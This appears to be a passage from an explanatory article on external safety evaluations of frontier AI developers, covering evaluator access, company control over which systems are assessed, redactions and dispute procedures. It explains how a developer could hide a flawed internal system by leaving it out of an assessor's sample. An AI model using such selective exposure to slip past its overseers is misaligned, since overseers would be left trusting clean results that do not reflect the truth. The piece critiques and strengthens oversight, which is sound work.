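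This is a better argument for restricting what evaluators publish than for restricting what they examine. If six METR employees can work safely with the tools Anthropic's own risk teams use, OpenAI could probably let a few carefully chosen people look beyond one training run. OpenAI already has its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, which avoids much of the risk of sending them files.

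Critics worry most about scope, because the company being assessed decides which systems the assessors examine. Suppose a developer has ten internal AI systems, one of which has a serious flaw. If an assessor examines six chosen at random, there is a 60% chance that the flawed one is among them. If the developer suspects which one is flawed and leaves it out, the assessor can't find the flaw, and the six clean results look the same as clean results from a random sample.

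The new arrangements reduce this problem but don't remove it. OpenAI picked the training run that METR will examine, but METR sets its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI chose the largest run so far, which doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything. Transluce's list of refused requests will let readers see at least some of the gaps. Earlier in the year, METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

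Redactions raise a similar difficulty, because a company's safety reasons and commercial reasons can be impossible to separate. Anthropic removed evidence that could help other developers move faster. People who fear a reckless race to build more powerful AI might welcome that, but it could also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Apollo's agreement forbids redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but such findings will often rest on confidential evidence.

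If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of the executives but is part of the foundation's board. An outside arbitrator with permission to read the disputed passages would be more convincing to people who don't already trust OpenAI.
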